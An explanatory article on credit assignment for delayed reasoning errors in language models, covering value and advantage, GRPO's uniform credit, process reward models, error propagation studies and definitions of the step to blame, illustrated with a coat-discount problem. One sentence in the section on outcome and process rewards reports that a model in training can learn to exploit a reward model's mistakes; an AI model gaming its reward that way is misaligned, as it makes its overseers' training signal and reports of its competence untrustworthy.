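# Credit assignment for delayed reasoning errors in language models: tracing a late failure to an earlier flawed premise

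## What is credit assignment, and what is a delayed reasoning error?

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each of many earlier decisions contributed to a later success or failure. Marvin Minsky posed it in 1961 for programs that play games such as chess. Such a program makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game but receives only one result, a win or a loss. The simplest method is to divide the credit equally among the decisions, but Minsky thought this could work only where they hardly depend on one another. That condition rarely holds in problem solving, because most late decisions depend on early ones.

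*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) quotes six later rewordings of Minsky's question from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The rewordings agree on the informal idea, but Pignatelli and colleagues found little discussion of what credit is mathematically. Their survey covers temporal credit, the share due to each decision in a sequence. Structural credit, the share due to each parameter in a neural network, is a separate problem.

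For a language model that reasons in writing, temporal credit assignment means deciding which line of the reasoning deserves credit or blame for the outcome. The hardest cases are delayed reasoning errors, in which the model adopts a false premise early, reasons validly from it, and fails only many lines later. Research on credit assignment has grown quickly. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 whose main contribution is a new way to assign credit when training language models.

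### Reasoning as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) describe the usual way of treating this as a decision process. The state is the problem and everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The reward is zero until the model stops, when it receives a single score for the whole answer.

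That number applies to a long text. Zhang puts a typical solution at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Single tokens are also too small to be useful units for assigning blame, so many researchers work with larger ones. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Thought MDP" (Markov decision process), in which each action is a whole thought and the final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their model marks the boundaries of its thoughts as it writes. Other groups divide the text afterwards, either into blocks of fixed length or at points where the model's next token was especially uncertain. Samanta and colleagues object that such cuts can leave a unit incomplete.

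A *step* is one self-contained unit of written reasoning, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a thought. A *prefix* is the problem plus all the steps written so far, and it is the state from which the model continues.

### A worked example

A shop reduces the price of a coat by 20%, then adds 10% tax, and the bill comes to $176. What was the original price? Suppose a model answers as follows.

| Step | What the model writes | Assessment |
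|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let P be the original price. | Sound |
| 2 | 20% off and 10% on make 10% off, so the bill is 0.9P. | False |
| 3 | So P = 176/0.9. | Follows from step 2 |
| 4 | P = 195.56. | Follows from step 3 |
| 5 | Check: 20% off 195.56 gives 156.44. | Correct arithmetic |
| 6 | Adding 10% tax gives 172.09, but the bill was 176. | Correct arithmetic, and the answer fails the check |

The tax applies to the reduced price, so the bill is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of P, and the original price was $200. Step 2 is the *originating step*, whose flaw caused the failure. Step 6 is the *surfacing step*, where the failure first becomes visible. The arithmetic in the three steps between them is correct. The *branch point* is the prefix just before the originating step, here the problem plus step 1, from which a better continuation was still possible.

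Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, also distinguish where an error enters from where it becomes observable. They point out that a checker who reads forward and stops at the first objectionable step may well stop where the error becomes observable.

Step 3 is hard to label right or wrong because it follows from step 2 but is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labeling prefixes instead of individual steps. A prefix counts as erroneous if it contains a logical error anywhere, so once a chain has gone wrong, every longer prefix is erroneous too. In the coat problem, the prefix ending at step 1 has no error and all the later ones are erroneous, including those that end with the correct arithmetic of steps 5 and 6.

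### Value and advantage

The other way to describe what happened at step 2 is by how it changed the model's chance of reaching a correct answer. The *value* of a prefix, V(s), is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer when it continues from that prefix. (With a reward of 1 or 0, this is the same as the average reward from there on.) Value depends on both the prefix and the model, since a model that often catches its own mistakes will have a higher value after step 2 than one that never does.

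The *advantage* of a step is how much better or worse it is than the model's average choice at that prefix. Because the next state is just the old text plus the new step, it reduces to a subtraction:

A(s, a) = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here, s is the prefix before step a, s′ is the prefix after it, and r is the reward at that step, which is zero except at the end.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose the model solves the coat problem three times in eight, so the value before any steps is 0.375. Step 1 only names the price P, which doesn't change the value, so its advantage is zero. After step 2 the model usually keeps using 0.9P to the end, so suppose the value drops to 0.05. The advantage of step 2 is then 0.05 − 0.375 = −0.325. Steps 3, 4 and 5 barely change the value. Step 6 may have a positive advantage, because a model that has written 172.09 where 176 should be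 is more likely to recheck its work. In this chain the model does not recheck its work and submits 195.56.

Real chains have a similar shape, at least in mathematics. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated advantages on part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most steps had little or none. A few steps determine the outcome, which is why they are worth finding. Researchers disagree about whether to blame the first false step or the one with the largest fall in value, which can be different steps.

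The true values are unknown during training, so a method has to estimate them or do without. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, estimates them with a *critic*, a second network that predicts the value of a prefix. The critic trains alongside the model to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that the answers eventually earn. Replacing the true values with the critic's predictions turns the subtraction above into the temporal-difference (TD) error. A setting called λ controls how strongly later TD errors count towards earlier steps.

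*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes two drawbacks of using a critic. A critic is usually about as large as the model it helps train, and its task is inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end. Long chains of reasoning make the task harder because the model may revise or contradict what it first wrote, so a partial answer is weak evidence about the final one.

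### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An *outcome reward* is a single reward for the final answer. A *process reward* is a separate reward or score for each step, and a *process reward model* (PRM) is a model trained or prompted to give these scores. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the tradeoff. Outcome rewards are reliable and hard to game if the checker is trustworthy, but they don't directly show which steps helped. PRMs give finer feedback, but they are learned models that can be biased or badly calibrated, and a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes.

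In the formal definitions of *The Critical Horizon* (2026), outcome supervision shows the learner what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct. The learner can therefore learn about a particular step only from differences in how often chains containing that step succeed. Process supervision also labels each step as correct or incorrect, which requires a human expert to judge every step or a formal verifier to check every inference.

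Wang and colleagues trace the modern PRM to work by Lightman and others in 2023 that produced PRM800K, a large set of human judgments on solution steps. Later projects such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM cut the cost by generating labels automatically. Human labels also contain errors, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that about 20% of those in PRM800K are incorrect.

PRMs and critics are easy to confuse, and some authors call both PRMs. A PRM that judges correctness should mark step 2 of the coat problem as wrong but may mark step 3 as correct, because it follows from step 2. A good critic would give a low score to every prefix from step 2 onwards, because it predicts success and doesn't judge the latest step separately.

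### How GRPO shares out the credit

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does without a critic. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Every token of answer i then gets this same Aᵢ. A positive advantage makes the tokens more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less probable.

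If three of eight answers to the coat problem are correct, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each incorrect answer gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77.

In the failed chain above, all six steps therefore receive −0.77. That penalty is appropriate for step 2, which introduced the false premise, but not for step 1, which was sound, or step 6, where the model did the most useful thing in the chain by checking its answer and recording the mismatch. This is close to Minsky's example of dividing credit into a million equal shares. Kazemnejad and colleagues explain that a group's average reward estimates value only for the bare problem, but methods such as GRPO use it as the baseline at every later point in the answer.

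Uniform credit is imprecise, but given enough samples it still assigns blame to the right step. Suppose all eight answers start with the same step 1. Across the group, that step receives a total credit of 3 × 1.29 − 5 × 0.77, which is zero up to rounding, as it should be. (The cancellation is exact if one ignores GRPO's division by the length of each answer.) The premise "0.9P" appears almost only in failed answers, so the penalties against it add up.

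But that takes many samples. Long answers to one problem soon diverge in wording and approach, so a sound step may appear only in one failed answer, with no matching step in a successful answer to offset the penalty. *R³L* (2026) describes the result as noise in the training signal, where a failure at the last step suppresses the correct reasoning before it. Conversely, a pointless or mistaken step that did no harm in a successful answer gets +1.29 like every other step.

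In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the first error in each of a set of failed chains, and more than 60% of those errors came after the 50th step. These positions are another model's judgments and will include some mistakes. If they are roughly right, a typical failed chain in that set contains dozens of good steps that GRPO discourages along with the bad one.

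GRPO can still work well with such crude credit assignment, and any case for finer credit has to account for that. DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 16 answers per question and rewards only for a correct final answer and the right format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### When every answer fails

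GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, but sometimes every answer in a group gets the same reward. If all eight answers to the coat problem are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the numerator of the formula 0 for each answer. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations add a small constant to it, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, so the division gives 0 instead of an error. The formula therefore assigns no credit or blame to any step in the eight answers. The only part of the update that remains is a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, which is unrelated to the coat problem. The same thing happens when every answer is right, though the loss matters less in that case.

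How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. That is about 2% for p = 0.375 and groups of eight, and about 85% for p = 0.01 and groups of 16. On a set of olympiad-level problems, Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of groups contained no correct answer at the start of training.

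Those failed chains may contain long stretches of good work and a single bad premise, but outcome-only GRPO discards them entirely. Measuring the value of each prefix does not always help. If the model fails from every prefix it reaches, the value is 0 before and after each step, so the subtraction that picked out step 2 of the coat problem gives 0 at every step.

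## Why does an error show up several steps after its cause?

In the coat problem, the false premise enters at step 2, but the first sign of trouble appears at step 6. The delay comes partly from how language models generate text and partly from reasoning itself, because a conclusion can follow validly from a false premise.

### The model builds on its own text

When a model writes step 3, its input is the text up to the end of step 2. Nothing in that text marks which statements the model checked and which it guessed. Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely continuations of whatever text it receives, so after "the bill is 0.9P" it is likely to divide by 0.9, even if that statement is wrong.

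*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in early chat models. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out: whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given US state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before showing any working, and GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time. The models then gave false justifications for their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

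ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims in this way, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In this pattern, called *hallucination snowballing*, an early mistake leads the model to write further falsehoods that it would not otherwise produce. The prime-number part of the test is weak because every proposed factor was wrong, so a model that leaned towards "no" would have done well.

Snowballing occurred in answers that began with a wrong conclusion, and also in chains that reasoned first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions made ChatGPT and GPT-4 far more accurate, but some failures remained. In one of them, ChatGPT wrote at step 3 that three flights leave city E, when only two do, and at step 4 it chose the flight that doesn't exist. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a snowballed claim of this sort.

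### Valid steps can follow from a false premise

Chen and Li (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Reasoning in Large Language Models with Thought Rollback*, describe three ways a chain of reasoning goes wrong. A bad step may spoil every step after it. A bad step may also cause no immediate mistake but lead to another bad step much later, for example because it supplies part of the solution that the model doesn't need until the end. Or a correct step may point in an unhelpful direction, in which case no false step caused the failure.

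Tracing such failures requires knowing which earlier steps each step relies on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) adds this information by linking each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps from which a checker can verify that step. These links turn the chain into a graph, called a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC).

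The graph separates two kinds of error. A *native error* is a mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation or an invalid inference. An *accumulation error* is a step that is valid in itself but has at least one incorrect premise. In the coat problem, each step depends on the one before, so the graph is a line. Step 2 is a native error, and steps 3 and 4 are accumulation errors. Read strictly, the definition also covers steps 5 and 6, because both depend on the price of $195.56. The label describes where a step's content comes from, not whether the step was useful, so it can apply even to step 6, the most useful step in the chain.

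The method first has a language model list the premises of each step. The model then checks for mathematical mistakes within the step itself and for logical mistakes against its premises, without seeing the rest of the chain. Finally, a graph search marks every otherwise valid step that rests on an incorrect one. The researchers compared this with a simpler method, in which the model sees the whole chain so far and labels the latest step directly. The results below are for failed answers to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems.

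| Checker | Type of step | Correctly labeled, whole chain | Correctly labeled, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Accumulation error | 12% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Native error | 61% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Correct step | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Accumulation error | 13% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Native error | 48% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | Correct step | 96% | 94% |

The simpler method's low figures show how hard a false premise is to detect once later steps build on it. Some of the improvement on accumulation errors comes from the design, since the graph search assigns that label automatically once the model has found the native error. That can't explain the improvement on native errors, which suggests that including the rest of the chain makes errors harder for the checker to find. The improvements come with more false alarms on correct steps, which can outweigh them for a small model.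 Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy on the harder MATH problems, for example, fell from 60% to 55%. The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and two of the researchers found problems with five of the 71 error labels they checked by hand.

### A premise fails only against independent information

Steps 3 and 4 of the coat problem could not expose the false premise because they only worked out its consequences. Steps 5 and 6 apply the discount and the tax separately, and step 6 then exposes the false premise by comparing the result with the bill of $176. If the model had instead checked its answer by calculating 0.9 × 195.56, it would have got 176.00 and the check would have passed. The length of the delay therefore depends on when, if ever, the chain uses information that doesn't rest on the premise.

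Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested how much information elsewhere in the text helps a model recover from an error. They took correct solutions to math word problems, changed a number that mattered to the answer, deleted everything after the change, and let the model continue. On GSM8K, GPT-4 still reached the right answer 95% of the time when the correct number also appeared earlier in the text. Its success rate fell to 79% when the number came from a new calculation and the model could not look it up. The rate fell to 26% when the researchers changed the number in two places, so that a later line agreed with the mistaken one. The model appeared to treat the repeated number as confirmation, although it was only a copy of the first error.

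The size of an error also affects how often a model recovers from it. When Yee and colleagues increased a number by 101 instead of by 1, GPT-4's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 79% to 98%, and Llama 3 70B's rose from 32% to 79%. This may be because general knowledge makes large errors look implausible. The wrong answer to the coat problem, $195.56, is a believable price for a coat, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the mistake. A model would be more likely to recheck an answer of $19,556.

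### One error makes others likelier

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the simplest account of long tasks. Each step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and the model never corrects a mistake. The probability of t correct steps in a row is then p^t, and the length of task that the model completes with probability s is

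H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error when p = 0.99, and about 693 when p = 0.999. Under this assumption, long chains fail more often, but no error causes another.

In one experiment, researchers gave each model a list of words with a number for each, and asked it, turn after turn, to add the number for a new word to a running total. They marked a turn correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so inherited errors did not count against it. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

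To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of input length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also became less accurate when the history contained errors.

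Self-conditioning differs from the spread of a false premise because a wrong total gives the model no logical reason to add badly next time. It probably happens because another wrong sum is the most natural continuation of a transcript full of them. In the coat problem, the false 0.9P doesn't make 176/0.9 harder to calculate, but self-conditioning would make a slip in that division somewhat more likely. If the model did slip, the chain would contain two native errors, and correcting only one would still leave the answer wrong.

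Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may not hold within a single chain of reasoning, where step 2 is still in the context while the model writes step 6. The Qwen3 models' context no longer included their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers.

Signs of error can also help a model recover. In another experiment, Yee and colleagues added ten random typos to the text before a changed number. All three models they tested then recovered more often, and Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%. This may be because typos make a text look unreliable without giving the model a pattern of wrong answers to continue.

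Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, offer a theory of snowballing that uses information theory. They distinguish the model's hidden thought at step l, written tₗ, from the text rₗ that expresses it. The information lost at that step is H(tₗ | rₗ), the uncertainty about the thought that remains once one has read the text. The snowball error, S, is the sum of these losses over all earlier steps. They then derive a minimum probability of error at step l:

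P(eₗ) ≥ [S/(l − 1) − H(eₗ)] / log(N − 1)

Here eₗ is the event that a reader reconstructs the wrong thought from the text, N is the number of possible thoughts, and H(eₗ) is a small correction. The main term, S/(l − 1), is the average information loss so far, so the bound rises along the chain only if later steps lose more information than earlier ones. The derivation assumes a similar trend, in which the text shares less and less information with the thought as the chain goes on. Gan and colleagues support this assumption with an estimate that longer answers to GSM8K problems share less information per token with the reference answer.

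The theory counts an error only when the text of a step loses information from the model's thought, so it doesn't cover every false premise. Step 2 of the coat problem may express a wrong thought exactly, and the formula would then count no error. Gan and colleagues extend the theory to whole chains by also assuming that the probability of a correct step falls exponentially with its position. That assumption is hard to reconcile with long chains that succeed. For example, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

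### Do early or late errors do more damage?

If errors spread through the steps that depend on them, early errors should do the most damage. Two studies tested this by injecting errors at different points in a chain, and their results appear to conflict.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted the steps after it, and let the model continue. They counted an error as *propagated* if the model followed it to a wrong answer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, used a similar procedure but numbered the steps and altered steps as late as the last one. They changed a value slightly or reversed an operation, such as turning a plus into a minus, and measured how much final-answer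 accuracy fell.

| | Jia and Mu | Zhang, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Problems | GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | GSM8K |
| Measure | Share of errors that propagate | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
| Earliest position | 33.5% (a quarter of the way) | 14.6 (step 2 of 4) |
| Middle position | 27.4% (halfway) | 29.6 (step 3 of 4) |
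| Latest position | 22.5% (three-quarters of the way) | 51.7 (step 4 of 4) |

(The figures for Zhang, Wu and colleagues are for changed values in four-step solutions.)

Much of the disagreement comes from the final step. Jia and Mu stopped three-quarters of the way through the chain, where the model usually had more reasoning to do. An error in step 4 of 4 probably alters the answer itself, and the model then has little left to write except that answer. So a large loss at that point doesn't show that errors spread more easily late in a chain.

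The propagation rate also varied by benchmark. Of the errors that Jia and Mu injected into Gemma's solutions, 3.9% propagated on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. They averaged the position effect over all three, so the two harder sets account for most of it.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues and Jia and Mu still disagree about what happens between halfway and three-quarters of the way through a solution, which correspond roughly to steps 2 and 3 of a four-step solution. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that the damage doubled between those points, while Jia and Mu found that it fell. The first result is weak evidence, because the paper's appendix gives quite different figures for changed values, with drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points at steps 2, 3 and 4. Those drops hardly vary with position. Four-step solutions are also far shorter than the failed chains that Yang and colleagues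 studied, which typically had dozens of steps.

The position effect that Jia and Mu found partly reflects how much reasoning remains after the error. Errors propagated 19.7% of the time when one or two steps remained, and 41.0% of the time when nine or more remained. When they compared only chains with three or four steps left, the steady decline from early to late errors disappeared. The rates were 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. They attribute the rate for late errors mainly to hard tasks with short solutions.

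More steps depend on an early error, but the model also has more chances to notice it. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the task's difficulty. When Jia and Mu moved from GSM8K to a harder arithmetic task and again changed only numbers and operations, propagation rose from 3.9% to 64.5%. Difficulty also mattered far more than the type of change they made to a step. However, they measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so "harder" means harder for that model.

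### Why many errors do no harm

Most injected errors did not lead to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu sorted these harmless errors into two groups. In a *bypass*, the model continues with correct reasoning as if the false step were not there. In the coat problem, it would write "the bill is 0.9P" and then, without comment, divide 176 by 0.88. In a *self-correction*, the model writes a correction, perhaps adding that the tax applies only to the reduced price.

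| Model | Problems | Bypassed | Self-corrected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | MMLU | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

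The model can bypass a false step only if it can get the right value from somewhere else. A false step does more harm on hard problems, where the model depends on what it has written, than on easy ones, where it can often work out the answer from the question with little influence from the written steps. The second model in the table, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, has low propagation rates, which suggests that training for reasoning makes recovery more common. The comparison is rough because that model's results come from a smaller and more selective sample.

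The split between bypass and self-correction is much less certain than the propagation rate. Another language model assigned these labels, and changing its instructions raised the share of harmless errors labeled bypasses from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators labeled 500 examples and agreed on every case of propagation, but they classed many supposed self-corrections as bypasses. They also judged that 40% of a small sample of propagated errors from BIG-Bench Hard were bypasses, so the 40.9% for Gemma is probably too high.

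Yee and colleagues had people label every recovery and found large differences between models. After a calculation error on GSM8K, GPT-4 reached the right answer with a visible correction in 52% of cases and without one in 27%. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 3% and 66%. Claude's silent recoveries contain a false step and a correct answer, with no explanation of how the model got from one to the other.

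All these rates may be too optimistic for models' own errors. The experiments start with problems the model has already solved, so the injected error contradicts reasoning it can do correctly. When a model makes its own mistake, it may have no better reasoning to fall back on. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar gap in detection. With the whole chain in view, GPT-4o labeled 75% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with inserted errors, but only 54% in solutions that had failed naturally. Of 74 natural failures by GPT-4 that Yee and colleagues examined, only seven involved a calculation error that then propagated.

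Blame is harder to assign when a model makes an error that its later steps don't use. If the model writes "0.9P" in step 2 but usually goes on to divide by 0.88, step 2 is false, but the value (the chance of reaching a correct final answer) hardly falls.

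## Which step is to blame, and how well can it be located?

Whether an unused error like this one counts as the cause of a failure depends on how one defines the responsible step. Researchers use three definitions, which identify the same step in the coat problem but different steps in harder cases. The choice of definition affects how people label training data and how they score models on *localization*, the task of naming the originating step in a failed chain.

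### Three definitions of the responsible step

Under the *first-error definition*, the step to blame is the earliest one that doesn't follow from the problem and the steps already verified. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition to test whether models can find mistakes in mathematics. Its annotators looked for wrong calculations, invalid inferences, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. The definition depends only on the text, so the verdict is the same whichever model wrote the chain.

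Under the *value-drop definition*, the responsible step is the one at which the model's chance of reaching a correct answer, called the value, falls most. If V₀ is the value before any steps and Vₜ is the value after step t, this is the step with the lowest Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁, which is also the step with the lowest advantage. Value depends on the model, so the choice of step does too. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that PRMs may follow either definition. Their own PRM judges whether each step is correct.

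The *replacement definition* picks the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, formalized it for teams of agents, which are language models that use tools and pass messages to each other. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the chain τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same chain with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is *decisive* if

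Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a chain contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one takes the blame.

Step 2 of the coat problem is to blame under all three definitions. It is the first false statement, the value falls there from 0.375 to 0.05, and replacing 0.9P with 0.88P leads to the right price of $200. Replacing step 3 with 176/0.88 would also lead to $200, which is why the replacement definition specifies the earliest such step.

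The step to blame must also be a mistake. In *HPFA*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) define the root cause as the earliest step where some replacement leads to success after the model rewrites everything that follows, but their formula doesn't require the original step to be wrong. Read literally, it would pick step 1 of the coat problem, because the model could replace "Let P be the original price" with another sound opening and then solve the problem three times in eight.

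### Where the definitions disagree

Three small cases separate the definitions.

- **A harmless first error.** The model begins the coat problem by remarking that the original price must be below $176, because the shop added tax. It never uses this false remark. It then writes 0.9P and fails as before.
- **A valid step into a dead end.** In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. The player pushes a box into a corner that isn't a target. The move is legal, but the box can never leave the corner.
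- **Two errors, each sufficient for failure.** The model writes 0.9P and later also misreads the question, so it reports the size of the discount instead of the original price.

| Case | First error | Largest fall in value | Earliest decisive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless first error | The remark | 0.9P | Depends on what happens to the later steps |
| Dead end | Not the push, which is legal | The push | The push, if a legal move can be a mistake |
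| Two sufficient errors | 0.9P | 0.9P, unless the model usually catches it | 0.9P or neither, depending on what happens to the later steps |

The replacement definition is hard to apply because it requires deciding what happens after the correction. One option is to change only the later steps that depend on the corrected one. Correcting the harmless remark then changes nothing, so the remark isn't decisive. If there are two sufficient errors, neither is decisive, because correcting one leaves the other to cause the failure.

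Another option is to let the model rewrite everything after the corrected step. It may then avoid the second error by luck. It may also solve the coat problem after a correction to the harmless remark, because it solves the problem three times in eight anyway. A single successful retry is therefore weak evidence that the corrected step caused the failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the later actions change "accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that every later step is correct, the first mistake always counts as decisive, even if it was harmless, and the replacement definition picks the same step as the first-error definition.

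Harmless errors are common on hard problems. Among solutions that reached the right answer, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues' annotators found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, and, in two harder collections, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Some of these errors are probably missing justifications rather than false statements. Even so, a training method that penalizes the first error in a failed chain will sometimes penalize a step that did not cause the failure.

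Dead ends are easiest to study in planning puzzles, where a solver can check both whether a move is legal and whether the goal is still reachable. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used such puzzles to generate about a million labeled steps for training PRMs. Illegal moves get 0, legal moves into a dead end get 0.25, moves that the player must later undo get 0.5, legal but inefficient moves get 0.75, and moves on a shortest plan get 1. Pisano and Navigli point out that this scale separates correctness from usefulness, whereas labels based on how often sampled continuations succeed measure only usefulness.

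In written mathematics, a model can usually abandon a failed approach and start another. Agents have less freedom to do this because some of their actions cannot be undone. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending a mistaken email and deleting an important file.

### How should one label the steps after the first error?

Steps that follow validly from an error, such as step 3 of the coat problem, are hard to call right or wrong, so Zheng, Zhang and colleagues label only the first error. Solutions in the second phase of PRM800K's test set end at the first error, so they contain no such steps. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes images, has separate tasks for finding the first error and finding every error.

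When labeling every step, one can either carry an error forward or judge each step on its own. Fan and colleagues carry errors forward. They give a step +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, each later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or begins an unrelated subtask. By this rule, steps 2 to 6 of the coat problem all get −1, because step 6 reports a mismatch but does not correct the error. A person judging each step on its own would mark only step 2 as wrong.

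Fan and colleagues compared the two rules on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. A judge model received eight attempts at each question. It predicted which attempts had succeeded and then used its own step labels to choose among them.

| Judge model | Right answers, errors carried forward | Right answers, each step judged alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
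| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Carrying errors forward probably helps because an attempt that builds at length on a false premise no longer gets a positive label for each valid step. Fan and colleagues conclude that the rule works when the judge can reliably tell which steps an error affects. The evidence is thin, though, because the three differences amount to two, seven and three questions in a set that, judging by the percentages, had 53.

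Models that judge reasoning often can't tell which steps an error affects. In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) asked vision-language models to judge each step of answers to questions about images. The models overestimated how far errors spread. In one answer, step 4 was wrong and step 5 relied only on step 3, but the model marked step 5 as wrong too. When the researchers inserted an error into the middle of a sound chain, the models marked many more steps as wrong, especially those after the error.

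Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly the opposite in text-only mathematics, where GPT-4o recognized only 13% of the steps that rested on a false premise. The tasks and labels differ, but the judges in both studies seem to have lost track of which steps depended on which. A judge that carries errors forward therefore needs something like the premise links of a PARC. Without them, its labels for later steps may be less useful than no labels at all.

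### How well do models find the first error in mathematics?

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions written by 12 open models. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each, and a label needed the agreement of three of them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because five experts could not produce that agreement. The model under test must either name the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. Its score is

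F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is its accuracy on flawed solutions and b is its accuracy on sound ones. This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is low. On Omni-MATH, for example, Llama 3.3 70B approved 90.5% of the sound solutions but found the right step in only 28.2% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of those figures is 59.4, but the F1 score is 43.0. A model that approved every solution would score 0.

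A PRM gives each step a score, so a researcher has to convert those scores into a position. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step whose probability of being valid is below 0.5. Gadetsky and colleagues instead calculate a probability for every possible position of the first error:

P(first error at step j) = (1 − cⱼ) × c₁ × c₂ × … × cⱼ₋₁

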